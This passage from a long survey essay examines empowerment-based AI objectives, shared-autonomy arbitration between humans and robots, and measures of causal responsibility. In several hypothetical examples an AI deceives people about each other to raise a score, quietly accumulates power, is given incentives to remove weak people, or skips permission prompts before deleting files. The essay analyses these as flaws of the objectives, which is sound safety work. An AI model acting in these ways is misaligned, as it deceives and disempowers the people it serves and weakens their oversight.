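In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it has this property, which they related to the idea in welfare economics that everyone has certain minimal rights. But with ξ = 1 the formula gives k = 1, so it protects a person's last bit only against gains to one other person. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0 while two others each rise from 1 bit to 3, the total penalty falls from 1.5 to 1.25 and P rises, even though the first person has lost the only choice they had.

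The protection is stronger when the others already have more. If they start with 10 bits each, gains to as many as 512 of them can't make up for the loss. But small gains still add up in a large population. With ξ = 1, it takes 580 people going from 3 bits to 3.01 to outweigh one person's fall from 1 bit to 0.

A designer could raise ξ to protect everyone's last bit against gains to 8 billion others who also have 1 bit, but this would take a ξ of about 33. At that value, an AI system would take a whole bit from each of 8 billion people with 4 bits to give a hundredth of a bit to someone with 1 bit. No choice of ξ escapes the dilemma from welfare economics, because P is replication invariant in the sense that the theorem requires. With a low ξ, maximizing the total can mean sacrificing the weakest person for tiny gains to a crowd, and with a very high ξ, the total behaves almost like the minimum.

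Heitzig and Potham worry that readers will find their inequality aversion extreme. It looks rather mild for a country when ξ = 1, though it may be extreme for two people.

### Time and uncertainty

An AI system's actions affect people's power for a long time, and it can rarely be sure how. The long-term aggregate L covers both:

L = −log₂ of the average of (sum over future moments of γ_r^u × 2^(−ηP))^ρ

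Here u is the number of steps until a moment, P is the aggregate power at that moment, and the average is over possible futures. The AI system's discount, γ_r, again gives later moments less weight.

The axioms constrain the choice less here than they did for P. They allow a rule that favors evenness, favors unevenness or is neutral, both across time and across possible futures. Heitzig and Potham choose evenness in both cases because they want the AI system to avoid swings and risks, so η (eta) and ρ (rho) are positive in the formula. For example, with both equal to 1 and only one moment to consider, an even chance of P = 1 or P = 3 is worth the same as a certain P = 1.68, and so less than a certain P = 2.

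The value of η also affects fairness between people. Suppose two people could either take turns, so that one has 1 bit of power and then 2 while the other has 2 and then 1, or both have 1 bit first and 2 bits later. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham wanted their objective to score taking turns higher, and required η to be above 1. The newer version requires only that η be positive. Without discounting, the two arrangements score the same when η is exactly 1, and when η is lower, the arrangement where both people are weak at the same time scores higher.

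The AI system then favours actions that lead to a higher L, without always taking the one with the highest L. This *soft* maximization is a precaution, because L almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and fully maximizing an imperfect measure tends to sacrifice whatever it omits. However, the 2025 version points out that if one of the available actions would destroy the world, a soft maximizer has a small probability of taking it.

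There is little experimental evidence so far. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door kept a human from reaching a goal that the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This result is encouraging as a test of I, but with only one human, it can't test how the objective divides power between people. The 2026 version relies on theory and on toy models of behaviors such as pausing and asking for confirmation. It leaves methods for larger worlds to a later paper and calls for independent attempts to find flaws.

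### Who is on the list

Anonymity is attractive when everyone is an adult but awkward when some people are children. Suppose a parent has 5 bits and a toddler has 1. With ξ = 1, giving the toddler a second bit raises P as long as the parent keeps more than 1.83 bits. An AI system that considered only the present would therefore take 3 bits from the parent to give the toddler one.

The long-term measure corrects part of this. Heitzig and Potham consider a person with about 100 attainable goals and a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. With γ_r = 0.99, the AI system lets the person keep the pill only if the probability that they take it at any step is below about one in a million. By the same reasoning, the system would put a gate at the top of the stairs for the toddler, and it would also stop an adult who wants to climb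 a dangerous mountain. The formula doesn't include whether the adult is entitled to take the risk.

The calculation might suit children better if it first combined each person's power over their whole life and only then combined people. A powerless childhood would then count as a phase that almost everyone goes through. The 2026 version describes this alternative in an appendix but keeps the original order for practical reasons. If η, ξ and ρ all equal 1 and the discounts are the same, both orders rank situations identically, so changing the order would help only with other settings.

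Changes in population cause a worse problem, because each person adds a penalty to the sum and so lowers P. Two people with 2 bits each have a P of 1, four such people have a P of 0, and eight have a P of −1. If one person has 3 bits and another has 1, P is 0.68, but it rises to 3 if the weaker person dies and is no longer counted. An AI system that maximized P would therefore have a reason to get rid of people with little power.

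The formal model avoids that result because its list of humans is fixed. If the dead person stays on the list with 0 bits, P falls to −0.17, as one would hope. But a fixed list has to include everyone who might be born. If possible people count as having 0 bits until their birth, each birth raises P, and the AI system has an incentive to bring about as many births as it can.

Dividing the total penalty by the number of people would stop P from falling just because a population grows. But it would violate the axiom about the all-powerful newcomer, and removing the weakest person would still count as an improvement. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that such problems, and the question of who counts as human, are likely to arise, and notes that welfare theory has them too. That's fair, but an economist who uses a flawed total to compare tax policies can ignore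 a silly result, whereas an AI system that acts on the total might not.

### Power that nobody has alone

P is built entirely from individual powers, but some important kinds of power belong to groups. Suppose several people decide by majority vote whether a lamp is on. Together they control the lamp completely, but each person has very little control over it. For each voter, C averages over everything the others might want, so the other votes are effectively coin tosses. The table assumes that people's only goals are "on" and "off", each equally likely.

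| How the lamp is decided | Each person's channel capacity | Each person's I, with ζ = 2 | The whole group's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people vote | 0.19 bits | 0.17 bits | 1 bit |
| Five people vote | 0.10 bits | −0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| 101 people vote | 0.005 bits | −0.78 bits | 1 bit |
| It is always on | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With five or more voters, abolishing the vote and leaving the lamp on raises everyone's I. It also raises P, so an AI system that maximized P would prefer to end the vote. This happens because the preference for reliability penalizes uncertainty about other people's votes as if it came from chance. Any ζ above 1 has the same effect once the electorate is large enough, whereas channel capacity is always slightly higher with the vote. The result would change if people's goals included deciding things together, or if the model accounted for voters often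 wanting the same thing.

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest also calculating the power of groups, based on which collective goals each group could attain. This calculation would reflect the loss of the vote. But five people can form 31 groups and 101 people can form about 2.5 × 10³⁰, so someone would have to decide which groups matter.

Treating people as individuals with separate goals also leads to a strange case of manipulation. Suppose two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, with the following chances of getting what they want.

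| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| I defect | 1 | 1/6 |

Each does better by defecting if the other cooperates, and by cooperating if the other defects. If their expectations are correct, one cooperates and the other defects. But if an AI system convinces both that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each succeeds three times in four. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, P is −3.3 in the honest case and −1.8 in the deceptive one, so the AI system prefers to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham, who constructed the example, suggest that the higher total might justify the deception, but also propose a penalty for giving people wrong beliefs about each other. The penalty seems wise, because people who discover that an AI system has lied to them about their neighbours will be harder to coordinate next time, and a one-round model leaves out that harm.

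The 2026 version leaves out one person's power over another, such as an employer's over an employee. Suppose the employer could dismiss the employee on a whim but has a reason to do so under only one of a hundred possible goals. C averages over those goals, so the employee's measured power barely falls, even though the employee may spend every day trying not to annoy the employer.

The total has no term for the AI system's own power either. In another 2025 example, an AI system opens boxes of switches, each of which controls some aspect of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels a human can read. The AI system gives those to the human and keeps the rest, because handing over useless switches would delay opening the next box. The human's power grows steadily, but the AI system's power grows faster, even though its objective doesn't reward this.

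### Which goals count, and who gets the resources

The size of I depends on how finely someone divides up the possible goals. A person who can paint a wall in any of eight shades of white has 3 bits if each shade is a goal. A person who can choose whether to stay in their town or leave has 1 bit. An inequality-averse total would treat the second person as needier, even if the first person can't leave their town and no matter how much they want to.

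Economists who study freedom of choice know this difficulty well. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu show that three plausible axioms together reduce judgments of freedom to counting the available options, a principle they call naive. The measure I also largely reduces to counting whenever a person can attain each goal with certainty.

One remedy is to take into account what people prefer, as Sen suggested. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows that a ranking that combines preferences with freedom can be *transitive*, meaning that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, only if people's preferences already agree with the ranking by freedom. A weaker kind of consistency is possible without that assumption. Heitzig and Potham's formula avoids this problem because it produces a single number, and ranking by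 a single number is always transitive. They mention that one could weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, but an AI system would then need beliefs about people's actual goals, which their approach was meant to make unnecessary.

The paper's appendix also proposes treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. The result then depends on how the designer describes the world. If the description records the colour of a wall to the nearest shade but a person's location only by country, the measure still counts choosing the paint as more power than moving around freely. The same problem arose with the robot in the corridor when its designer recorded positions to the nearest 10 centimetres.

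Finally, equal power doesn't always require equal resources. Suppose an AI system can divide a resource between two people, and m units give a person f(m) bits. If each unit adds no more bits than the one before, the AI system splits the resource equally. But some resources have increasing returns, like the parts of a boat, which are of little use until someone has most of them. In Heitzig and Potham's example, f(m) = m², and ξ and η both equal 1. If there is only 1 unit, the AI system gives all of it to one person.

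| Total | Split | Bits | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | Equal | 0.25 and 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 unit | All to one person | 1 and 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 units | Equal | 4 and 4 | 3 |
| 4 units | All to one person | 16 and 0 | −0.00002 |

The objective gives everything to one person only when the resource is scarce. With 4 units, it strongly favours the equal split. Giving everything to one person seems defensible for boat parts, if the two people draw lots for them. But the formula doesn't require a lottery, so an AI system that used it repeatedly could favour the same person whenever the resource was scarce.

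Heitzig and Potham think it plausible that each unit of money adds the same number of bits of power, since one can pay other people to make choices in one's favour. This assumption leads to an equal split, as does a more detailed model in which each unit buys control over one yes-or-no feature of the world. But the people who are paid give up some of their own power by making choices for someone else, and a full account would have to subtract that loss.

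## How humans and robots divide control over a single action

The measures so far assume that each agent has its own actions. But in a wheelchair that steers around furniture, or a robot arm with a joystick, the person and the machine both send commands, and the motors can carry out only one. Roboticists call such systems *shared autonomy*, and *arbitration* is the rule that combines the two commands into one action. Arbitration determines how much the person's command affects the action, so it also affects their empowerment.

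### Blending two commands

The simplest rule is a weighted average, known as *linear blending*:

u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot

Here u is the command the motors receive and α is the robot's share. At α = 0 the person controls the robot directly, and at α = 1 the joystick does nothing. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, studied what users consider good arbitration and concluded that it should depend on how confident the robot is in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

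In a typical system, the robot guesses the person's goal from their joystick input and raises α as it becomes more confident. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) does this but never lets α exceed 0.8, so that the person always has some control.

The Gaussian capacity formula shows how much control that is. Suppose the human's command has an average power of 15, and disturbances with a power of 1, such as slipping wheels, act after the blending. Suppose also that the robot's command doesn't depend on the human's. Blending multiplies the human's signal by (1 − α), and therefore its power by (1 − α)², so the human has

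½ log₂(1 + 15 · (1 − α)²) bits

The robot's command doesn't appear in the formula because a person who knows the command can subtract its effect. If the person can't predict the command, it acts as extra noise. The table assumes that the robot's command also has a power of 15. The last column shows what happens when the person and the robot command full speed in opposite directions.

| Robot's share α | Bits if the human knows the robot's command | Bits if they can't predict it | Resulting speed |
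|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 100%, the human's way |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.42 | Standstill |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 60%, the robot's way |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100%, the robot's way |

When α is at its cap of 0.8, a person pulling back as hard as they can will slow the robot but not stop it. The safety of the cap therefore depends on how quickly the robot loses confidence and lowers α.

How many bits the human loses also depends on where the noise comes from. If the only disturbance is a tremor in the person's hand, blending shrinks the tremor along with the command, and the human keeps 2 bits at any α below 1. If the noise comes from the wheels, the human could make up for the loss at α = 0.8 by pushing the joystick five times as hard, but not if it is already at its limit.

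### What the robot's guess gives back

A robot that infers the goal from the joystick can give the human back some of the lost control, because the human's command then also affects the motors through the robot's guess. Suppose there is a cup on the left and a bowl on the right, α is 0.8, and the robot drives at full strength towards whichever side the joystick points. If the human pushes fully left, the two commands agree, and the arm moves as if the human were in sole control. Noise would make a left push look like a right push less than once in 10,000 times, so the human has almost exactly 1 bit, compared with 0.34 when the robot ignores the joystick.

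With four objects and a robot that always guesses correctly, the human would have 2 bits even at α = 1, as many as with direct control. But these bits concern only which object the hand reaches. The human can't choose the hand's path or use the arm for anything outside the robot's list of goals, such as waving to someone.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) addresses the case where the person's goal is not on the robot's list. The robot estimates how well each listed intention explains the person's input. If even the best explanation is poor, the robot reduces its share of control, so a person who starts to wave with the arm regains control of it. An incomplete list then limits how much the robot can help, but has much less effect on what the person can do.

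A guess based on past inputs can also be slow to change. Suppose each input towards the cup makes the cup four times as likely relative to the bowl, and each input towards the bowl does the opposite. After five inputs towards the cup, the odds are 1,024 to 1. If the person decides they want the bowl, they have to give five inputs towards the bowl before the robot considers the two equally likely. They still have 1 bit of empowerment over the whole movement, but for a while they have little influence over what the robot contributes.

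### Helping before the goal is clear

When a robot can't tell which goal the person has, a rule that ties α to confidence gives them little or no help. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, point out that this is a particular problem on a cluttered table. Their robot instead plans for all the possible goals at once. It chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost:

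Q(b, a, u) = sum over goals g of b(g) · Q_g(x, a, u)

In this formula, b(g) is the probability the robot assigns to goal g, x is the robot's position and u is the user's input. Q_g is the total cost from now on if g is the goal.

Suppose a hand is 5 units away from each of two objects, one 3 units to the left and 4 ahead, the other 3 to the right and 4 ahead. Moving one unit straight ahead brings the hand 0.76 units closer to both. Moving one unit directly towards the left object brings it 1 unit closer to that object but only 0.18 closer to the other, an average of 0.59. If the user is equally likely to want either object, the robot should therefore start by moving straight ahead, and it can do so before it knows which one the user wants.

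The name *hindsight optimization* comes from a simplification in this formula, which treats the robot as if it will learn the true goal right after the current step. This makes the calculation fast, but it also means that the robot never acts just to gather information, for example by moving the wrong way to see whether the user objects. In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues simplified further by calculating future costs as if the user were about to let go of the joystick and leave the rest to the robot.

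The robot calculates the probabilities b(g) by assuming that users choose roughly efficient inputs for their goal. An input that is inefficient for reaching the cup makes the cup less likely to be the goal. Javdani and colleagues count only the user's inputs as evidence, not the hand's movement. Otherwise the robot would push the hand towards the cup, treat that movement as evidence that the user wanted the cup, and push harder.

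The robot is also penalized for the squared difference between its action and the user's command. If the other penalties change at a constant rate with the hand's position, the best action is the user's command plus a push towards the likely goals. Unlike blending, this method doesn't shrink the user's command. By the capacity formula, the user keeps 2 bits if they can predict the push, but only 0.48 bits if they can't and the push is as strong as their command.

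### Faster, but less in control

Javdani and colleagues compared this method with blending in a study of ten people, all with experience in robotics. Each used both systems to make a robot arm pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimization, they were significantly faster (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021).

Hindsight optimization may have been faster partly because of the version of blending it was compared with. That version's confidence depended on how close the hand was to an object, so it gave no help at the start of each trial, whereas hindsight optimization helped immediately. A blending system that set α from the inferred probabilities might have done better.

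Users tended to prefer blending, although they were slower with it. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.90 out of 7 and hindsight optimization 4.10. On another scale, where 1 meant a preference for blending and 7 a preference for hindsight optimization, the average was 2.90. Neither result was statistically significant, but with ten people only a large difference would have been. Users also reported feeling more in control with blending, and one said of hindsight optimization, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own".

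The two systems differed less when users rated whether the robot did what they wanted. This makes sense if hindsight optimization took people to the object they wanted along a path they hadn't chosen. If S′ is the object that ends up in the robot's hand, users had about the same control with both systems. If S′ is the whole path, an unpredictable push could remove most of their bits of control. How much control users feel they have may depend more on the path than on the object.

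People's preferences also varied with how they used the robot. Some who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the task and only corrected it, while those who preferred blending often opposed its movements. One user disliked the faster system at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved.

The researchers' result is weak evidence that some people will accept a slower robot in return for more control. It surprised them because earlier studies had found that people were happy to give up control for speed. They knew of an exception, a study of people with spinal cord injuries who preferred more control over an assistive robot, but the more autonomous mode in that study was no faster.

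Showing people what the robot has inferred might help if unpredictability is part of the problem. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), which still uses linear blending, notes that users usually can't see the robot's beliefs about their goal. It considers one display that draws a box around the object the robot has inferred is the most likely goal, and another that draws boxes around all the candidates and colours them by confidence. At α = 0.5, a display that made the robot's command fully predictable would raise the user's empowerment from 0.42 to 1.12 bits without changing the arbitration rule.

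### When averaging two safe plans causes a collision

Suppose a person in a motorized wheelchair is heading straight for a pedestrian. The software would steer the chair to pass 1 metre to the left, and the person steers to pass 0.8 metres to the right. Either path would be safe, but at α = 0.5 the blended path is only 0.1 metres to the left, so the chair hits the pedestrian.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traces this problem to the way the software makes its plan. It picks its single best path without regard to the person, and only then averages the two. Trautman proposes choosing the person's intended path h, the robot's path r and everyone else's paths c together, so as to maximize

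exp(−(h − r)² / 2γ) · p(h) · p(r, c)

The first term, which Trautman calls "agreeability", is high when the robot's path is close to the person's, and a smaller γ ties the two paths more tightly. The term p(h) is the probability that the person intends path h, given their inputs, and p(r, c) is high when the robot and the people around it can pass each other safely and efficiently.

Suppose the chair's software gives 60% probability to paths around 1 metre to the left and 40% to paths around 1 metre to the right. If the person clearly wants to pass at 0.8 metres to the right, agreeability makes every path on the left very unlikely. If the software's paths on each side have a variance of 0.1 and γ is also 0.1, the best choice is 0.9 metres to the right. The chair passes safely on the side the person chose, even though the software initially gave the left a slightly higher probability.

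Trautman shows that linear blending is a special case of this method. It results if the joystick shows exactly what the person intends and the software's preferred paths form a single bell curve with variance σ. The robot's share is then

α = γ / (σ + γ)

So the fewer paths the software classes as acceptable, the more control it takes. But when a pedestrian is ahead, the chair has to pass on the left or right and avoid the middle, and a single bell curve can't represent that.

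Trautman also criticizes systems that guess a goal from the person's input, plan for that goal, and then blend the plan with the person's input. The plan already takes the person into account, so he sees no statistical justification for the blending. Blending may still have a practical justification, because it lets the person act directly if the guess is wrong.

Trautman proves that blending is in general suboptimal for the combination of agreeability, safety and efficiency. This result has limited significance because his own method maximizes that combination by design, and it doesn't show that people would feel more in control with his method. The method also needs a good model of the person. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), many of the probabilistic approaches represent the user's intention as a bell curve centred on their current input. If someone is still pointing straight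 at the pedestrian because they haven't made up their mind, such a model would represent them as wanting to go straight ahead.

### Overruling only the worst commands

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid averaging altogether. Their software "copilot" learns by trial and error to estimate the value Q of each possible action, and it then carries out whichever acceptable action is most similar to the user's command. An action is acceptable if

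Q(action) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − τ) · (Q(best) − Q(worst))

where τ is the copilot's tolerance. (The paper calls it α, but a higher value gives the user *more* control, the reverse of blending.)

Suppose there are six possible actions, with values of 10, 9, 7, 5, 2 and 0. If the copilot accepts all of them, the user has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of control. With τ = 0.6, the copilot accepts only actions worth at least 4, which leaves four actions and 2 bits. With τ = 0.2, two actions and 1 bit remain, and with τ = 0 the copilot always takes the best action. This calculation treats the values as fixed, but the copilot takes the user's command into account when it estimates them, so a user can have some control even at τ = 0 by signalling what they want.

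Reddy and colleagues want the copilot to stay close to the user's command because people steer by watching the effects of what they do. If the copilot keeps ignoring their commands, those commands get worse and give the copilot less to learn from.

Twelve people tested the copilot in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags that the copilot can't see. Each person played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot. All twelve landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot. The pairs also reached the landing site more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more. Counting only crashes would therefore have favoured removing the human, although only the human knew where to land.

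Players were mostly positive, but found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in stabilizing the craft. This may be partly because its rule measures each action against the gap between the best and the worst. Even when all six actions are almost equally good, the copilot rejects the worst one, though accepting it would do no harm. With a fixed limit on how much value a command may lose, the copilot would accept the player's command in such cases.

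A user's control also depends on whether the copilot interprets their signals correctly. One simulated pilot fired only the side thrusters, to signal the direction of the landing site, and ignored gravity. It landed successfully in 46% of games with a copilot trained on that pilot, but in at most 10% with copilots trained on other pilots or without a pilot. A person who borrows someone else's assistant might lose control in the same way, even if τ stays the same.

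Reddy and colleagues also asked four people to land a real drone with its camera pointing at an object that only the pilot knew. The copilot's tolerance was 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the pilot's commands always went through unchanged and the copilot flew when the pilot let go. People turned the camera first and then let the copilot land. They landed much better with the copilot, though the researchers call the evidence mainly anecdotal because there were so few pilots. Because the copilot never overruled a pilot's command, the experiment supports taking turns more than overruling people.

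### Whose mistake is a disagreement?

When the human's command differs a lot from the robot's, either of them could be wrong. Reddy and colleagues' copilot treats commands it rates poorly as human mistakes. *BlenDAgger* (2026) instead assumes that the robot is wrong. Its robot learns a task by imitation, and a human steps in to correct it. The human gets more control when their command differs from the robot's, when the robot is uncertain, and when they push hard.

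*BlenDAgger* also sets the shares separately for horizontal movement, height and rotation. A person who only wants to raise the arm can take over its height and leave the rest to the robot. The system changes the shares gradually so the person has time to react.

Both assumptions suit their settings, because a beginner at Lunar Lander often makes mistakes and a demonstrator is there to correct the robot's mistakes. A home robot would face both kinds of disagreement, sometimes with the same person. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) points out that people often lose control authority when the robot is very confident about what they want. It describes an alternative, *minimum intervention*, in which the system replaces the user's command only if that command would lead to an unsafe state.

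Intervening only when the person is close to danger seems a better default for a robot that doesn't know which kind of disagreement it faces. The designer still has to define "unsafe", but the robot doesn't need to guess the person's goal, and the person otherwise keeps control. However, this doesn't help someone who is safe but can't do what they want, and people with disabilities would use such a robot mainly for that help.

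### Rewarding the human's empowerment

The assistant in *AvE* doesn't guess the human's goal. Its reward is the ordinary task reward plus a weighted bonus for the human's empowerment. In the paper's first test, heavy blocks trap a simulated person on a grid. A robot can move the blocks but can't see the person's goal. The table shows how often the person reached the goal over 100 trials and the average number of steps in successful trials.

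| Robot's method | Person in a corner, two blocks | Person in the centre, four blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximizes the person's empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

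Inferring the goal worked best when the robot had a short, correct list of possible goals. In the failures, the robot put a block on the goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the robot no further information, so neither moved again. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would have moved the block, because a trapped person has few options.

The second test used Reddy and colleagues' copilot in Lunar Lander. Calculating actual empowerment would have taken too long during a game, so the researchers used a rough estimate. The program simulates ten random flights from the lander's current state and measures how widely their final positions vary. The bonus increases with that variation.

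Twenty people played 50 games with a copilot trained on this bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and in 17% without it (p < 0.0001). The copilot with the bonus steadied and slowed the craft, which gave players more time to steer.

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | Without the bonus | With the bonus | Corrected p-value |
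|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 3.6 | 4.7 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful commands | 5.35 | 4.5 | 0.371 |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 5.55 | 6.4 | 0.007 |

The p-values account for the researchers having asked several questions, and only the last difference is statistically significant. Still, players' sense of control didn't fall as performance rose, as it did in Javdani and colleagues' study. One reason may be that the copilot without the bonus sometimes took over and flew the wrong way, so people could gain both performance and control by switching to the one with the bonus. Nobody in the main comparison flew alone, so it doesn't show whether either copilot made players feel more in control than having no copilot.

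The landing rates are good evidence that the bonus helped, but weaker evidence that it increased the *human's* empowerment. The ten random flights depend on the lander's state and not on who is flying it, so the bonus would be just as large if the copilot ignored every command the player gave. It is closer to a measure of the joint empowerment of the player and the copilot. Players said they gained stability but lost some control of the side thrusters, which fits this reading. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

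To measure the player's own control, the program would have to vary only the player's commands, pass them through the arbitration rule, and look far enough ahead. In a simple case, such as blending the player's commands with those of a robot that ignores them, overruling a command can only reduce the player's control over a single step. An assistant that maximized the player's bits over that step would therefore choose α = 0 and never help. But a player who then crashes has no control over the lander, so over a longer period, a copilot that overrules one fatal command can leave the player with more bits than one that never interferes.

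### Handing back at points of choice

In written work, an assistant and a person can take turns instead of blending commands. The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained follows such an arbitration rule. Its share of control is 1 while the next characters are easy to guess and 0 when they aren't.

A probability threshold can limit how much choice the assistant takes over, however much it writes. Suppose the assistant may write a continuation only if a language model gives the whole of it a probability of at least 1/4. The continuation then contains at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of surprise, whether it is 10 characters long or 1,000. Linear blending at α = 0.8 instead applies the same weighting to every command, including those that matter most to the person. A programmer can also reject a suggestion or delete it afterwards, while someone whose robot arm has knocked over a glass can't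 undo that with the joystick.

The rule's weakness is that a predictable choice can still be important. Suppose an assistant asks for permission before it deletes files, and the programmer agrees 99 times out of 100. Each answer then carries only about 0.08 bits on average. An assistant that handed back control only where people are unpredictable would stop asking, even though the one refusal might have saved a month of work. The 0.08 bits is an *effective* empowerment, the kind of figure that Myers, Ellis and colleagues' method uses, whereas the capacity of the permission step is a full bit.

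## Who decided the outcome: counterfactual dependence and degrees of responsibility

Suppose the programmer agrees to one more deletion, and the files turn out to contain a month of work. Before answering, the programmer had 1 bit of empowerment over those files, because a refusal would have saved them. Empowerment measures what the programmer could have done, but whether the programmer, the assistant or both decided the outcome is a question about *responsibility* for something that has already happened.

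Lawyers and philosophers often start with the *but-for test*. An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Here, both the assistant's proposal and the programmer's consent are but-for causes, and the test doesn't measure how much each contributed.

At the staircase lamp, both switches pass the test in every position. If the lamp is on, moving either switch would have left it off. This is still true when the AI system sets its switch by a secret coin toss, which leaves the human with 0 bits of empowerment. The human's choice still affects the outcome every time, but the human can't predict how, so a person can cause an outcome without having any control over it.

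### When no single action made the difference

The but-for test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, the candidate would still have won if any one voter had abstained or voted the other way, so the test implies that no voter caused the victory.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of *actual causation* deals with such cases. It describes the world with variables, such as each person's vote, and equations for how they affect each other. For an action to be an actual cause of an outcome, both must have occurred, and the outcome must depend on the action under some *contingency*, a setting of other variables. Further conditions ensure that the contingency alone isn't responsible for the change in outcome and that the cause has no superfluous parts. Each of the 11 voters is an actual cause, because if five of the others had voted differently,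 the result would have been 6–5, and changing that voter's vote would have reversed it.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. An action's *degree of responsibility* is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the outcome depend on the action. If the action is not a cause, the degree is 0. In the 11–0 vote, k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each of the six has a degree of 1, while the five on the losing side have 0. These degrees are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 6 in the close vote and about 1.8 in the unanimous one.

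The same formula applies when a human and an AI system both approve an action. If the action needed both approvals, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If either approval was enough, each has a degree of 1/2.

Whether something counts as a cause depends on which variables the model includes. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) gives the example of a lung cancer model with no variable for smoking, in which smoking can't be a cause. Halpern considers this dependence a good feature because it moves the argument to which model describes the world better. That seems right, but the dependence also gives a lot of influence to whoever draws up the model after an accident.

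The degree of responsibility also depends on which contingencies count. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2, because one change (Billy doesn't throw) would make her throw decisive, and they give Billy 0. If the contingency that Billy throws and misses were also allowed, Suzy's degree would be 1, because Billy's rock never hit the bottle and so this contingency changes nothing that actually happened to the bottle. Halpern and Pearl considered a stricter definition that excludes unreasonable contingencies, such as a perfect thrower missing.

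The AI system that copies the human's switch raises the same problem. The human chooses 0, the AI system follows, and the lamp stays off. If we hold the AI's switch at 0 and move only the human's, the lamp comes on, so the human's degree of responsibility for the darkness is 1. If we exclude this case because the AI system always copies, the human's degree is 0. The second answer is better, because the human could not have turned the lamp on. But to reach it, an investigator needs to know the AI system's policy, which a record of the two switch positions doesn't show.

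Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from *blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they know. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. One can also calculate blame from what a person *should* have known, so a reviewer who never asked whether the approval button worked could not avoid blame by pleading ignorance. Neither measure accounts for intentions, and Chockler and Halpern don't present either as a moral judgment.

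### The chance of casting the deciding vote

One can also apply the but-for test before anyone votes. A voter's *Banzhaf power* is the chance that their vote will decide the result if everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. On a committee of five, a member decides the result when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5% of the time.

Now suppose the committee gives an AI system some votes of its own, which the system always casts together. The table shows how the balance changes, with channel capacities in brackets.

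| Committee | Each human's voting power | AI system's voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 0.375 (0.10 bits) | – |
| Five humans, AI system with 2 votes | 0.25 (0.05 bits) | 0.625 (0.30 bits) |
| Five humans, AI system with 4 votes | 0.063 (0.003 bits) | 0.938 (0.80 bits) |
| Five humans, AI system with 6 votes | 0 (0 bits) | 1 (1 bit) |

In the third row, the humans still have five of the nine votes, but they can overrule the AI system only if they all agree. The AI system has four times as many votes as any one human but 15 times as much voting power, partly because it casts its votes as a block. If two AI systems had one vote each and voted independently, each human would have a voting power of 0.31, compared with 0.25 if one system cast both votes. Copies of the same model would probably vote alike, so giving them separate seats on a committee may in effect create a block.

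Banzhaf power assumes that the other voters decide by coin toss, which is often a poor assumption. If the AI system always sides with the majority of the humans, each human is decisive 37.5% of the time, however many votes the system has. Banzhaf power doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the voting rules.

### Groups that could have acted differently

Measures of individual responsibility can assign almost none to anyone for something that a group plainly did. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more fishermen overfish, the fish will die out. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die out. Every fisherman can truthfully claim that holding back would have made almost no difference. Companies that each hand a few decisions to AI systems because their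 competitors will do so anyway could make the same claim.

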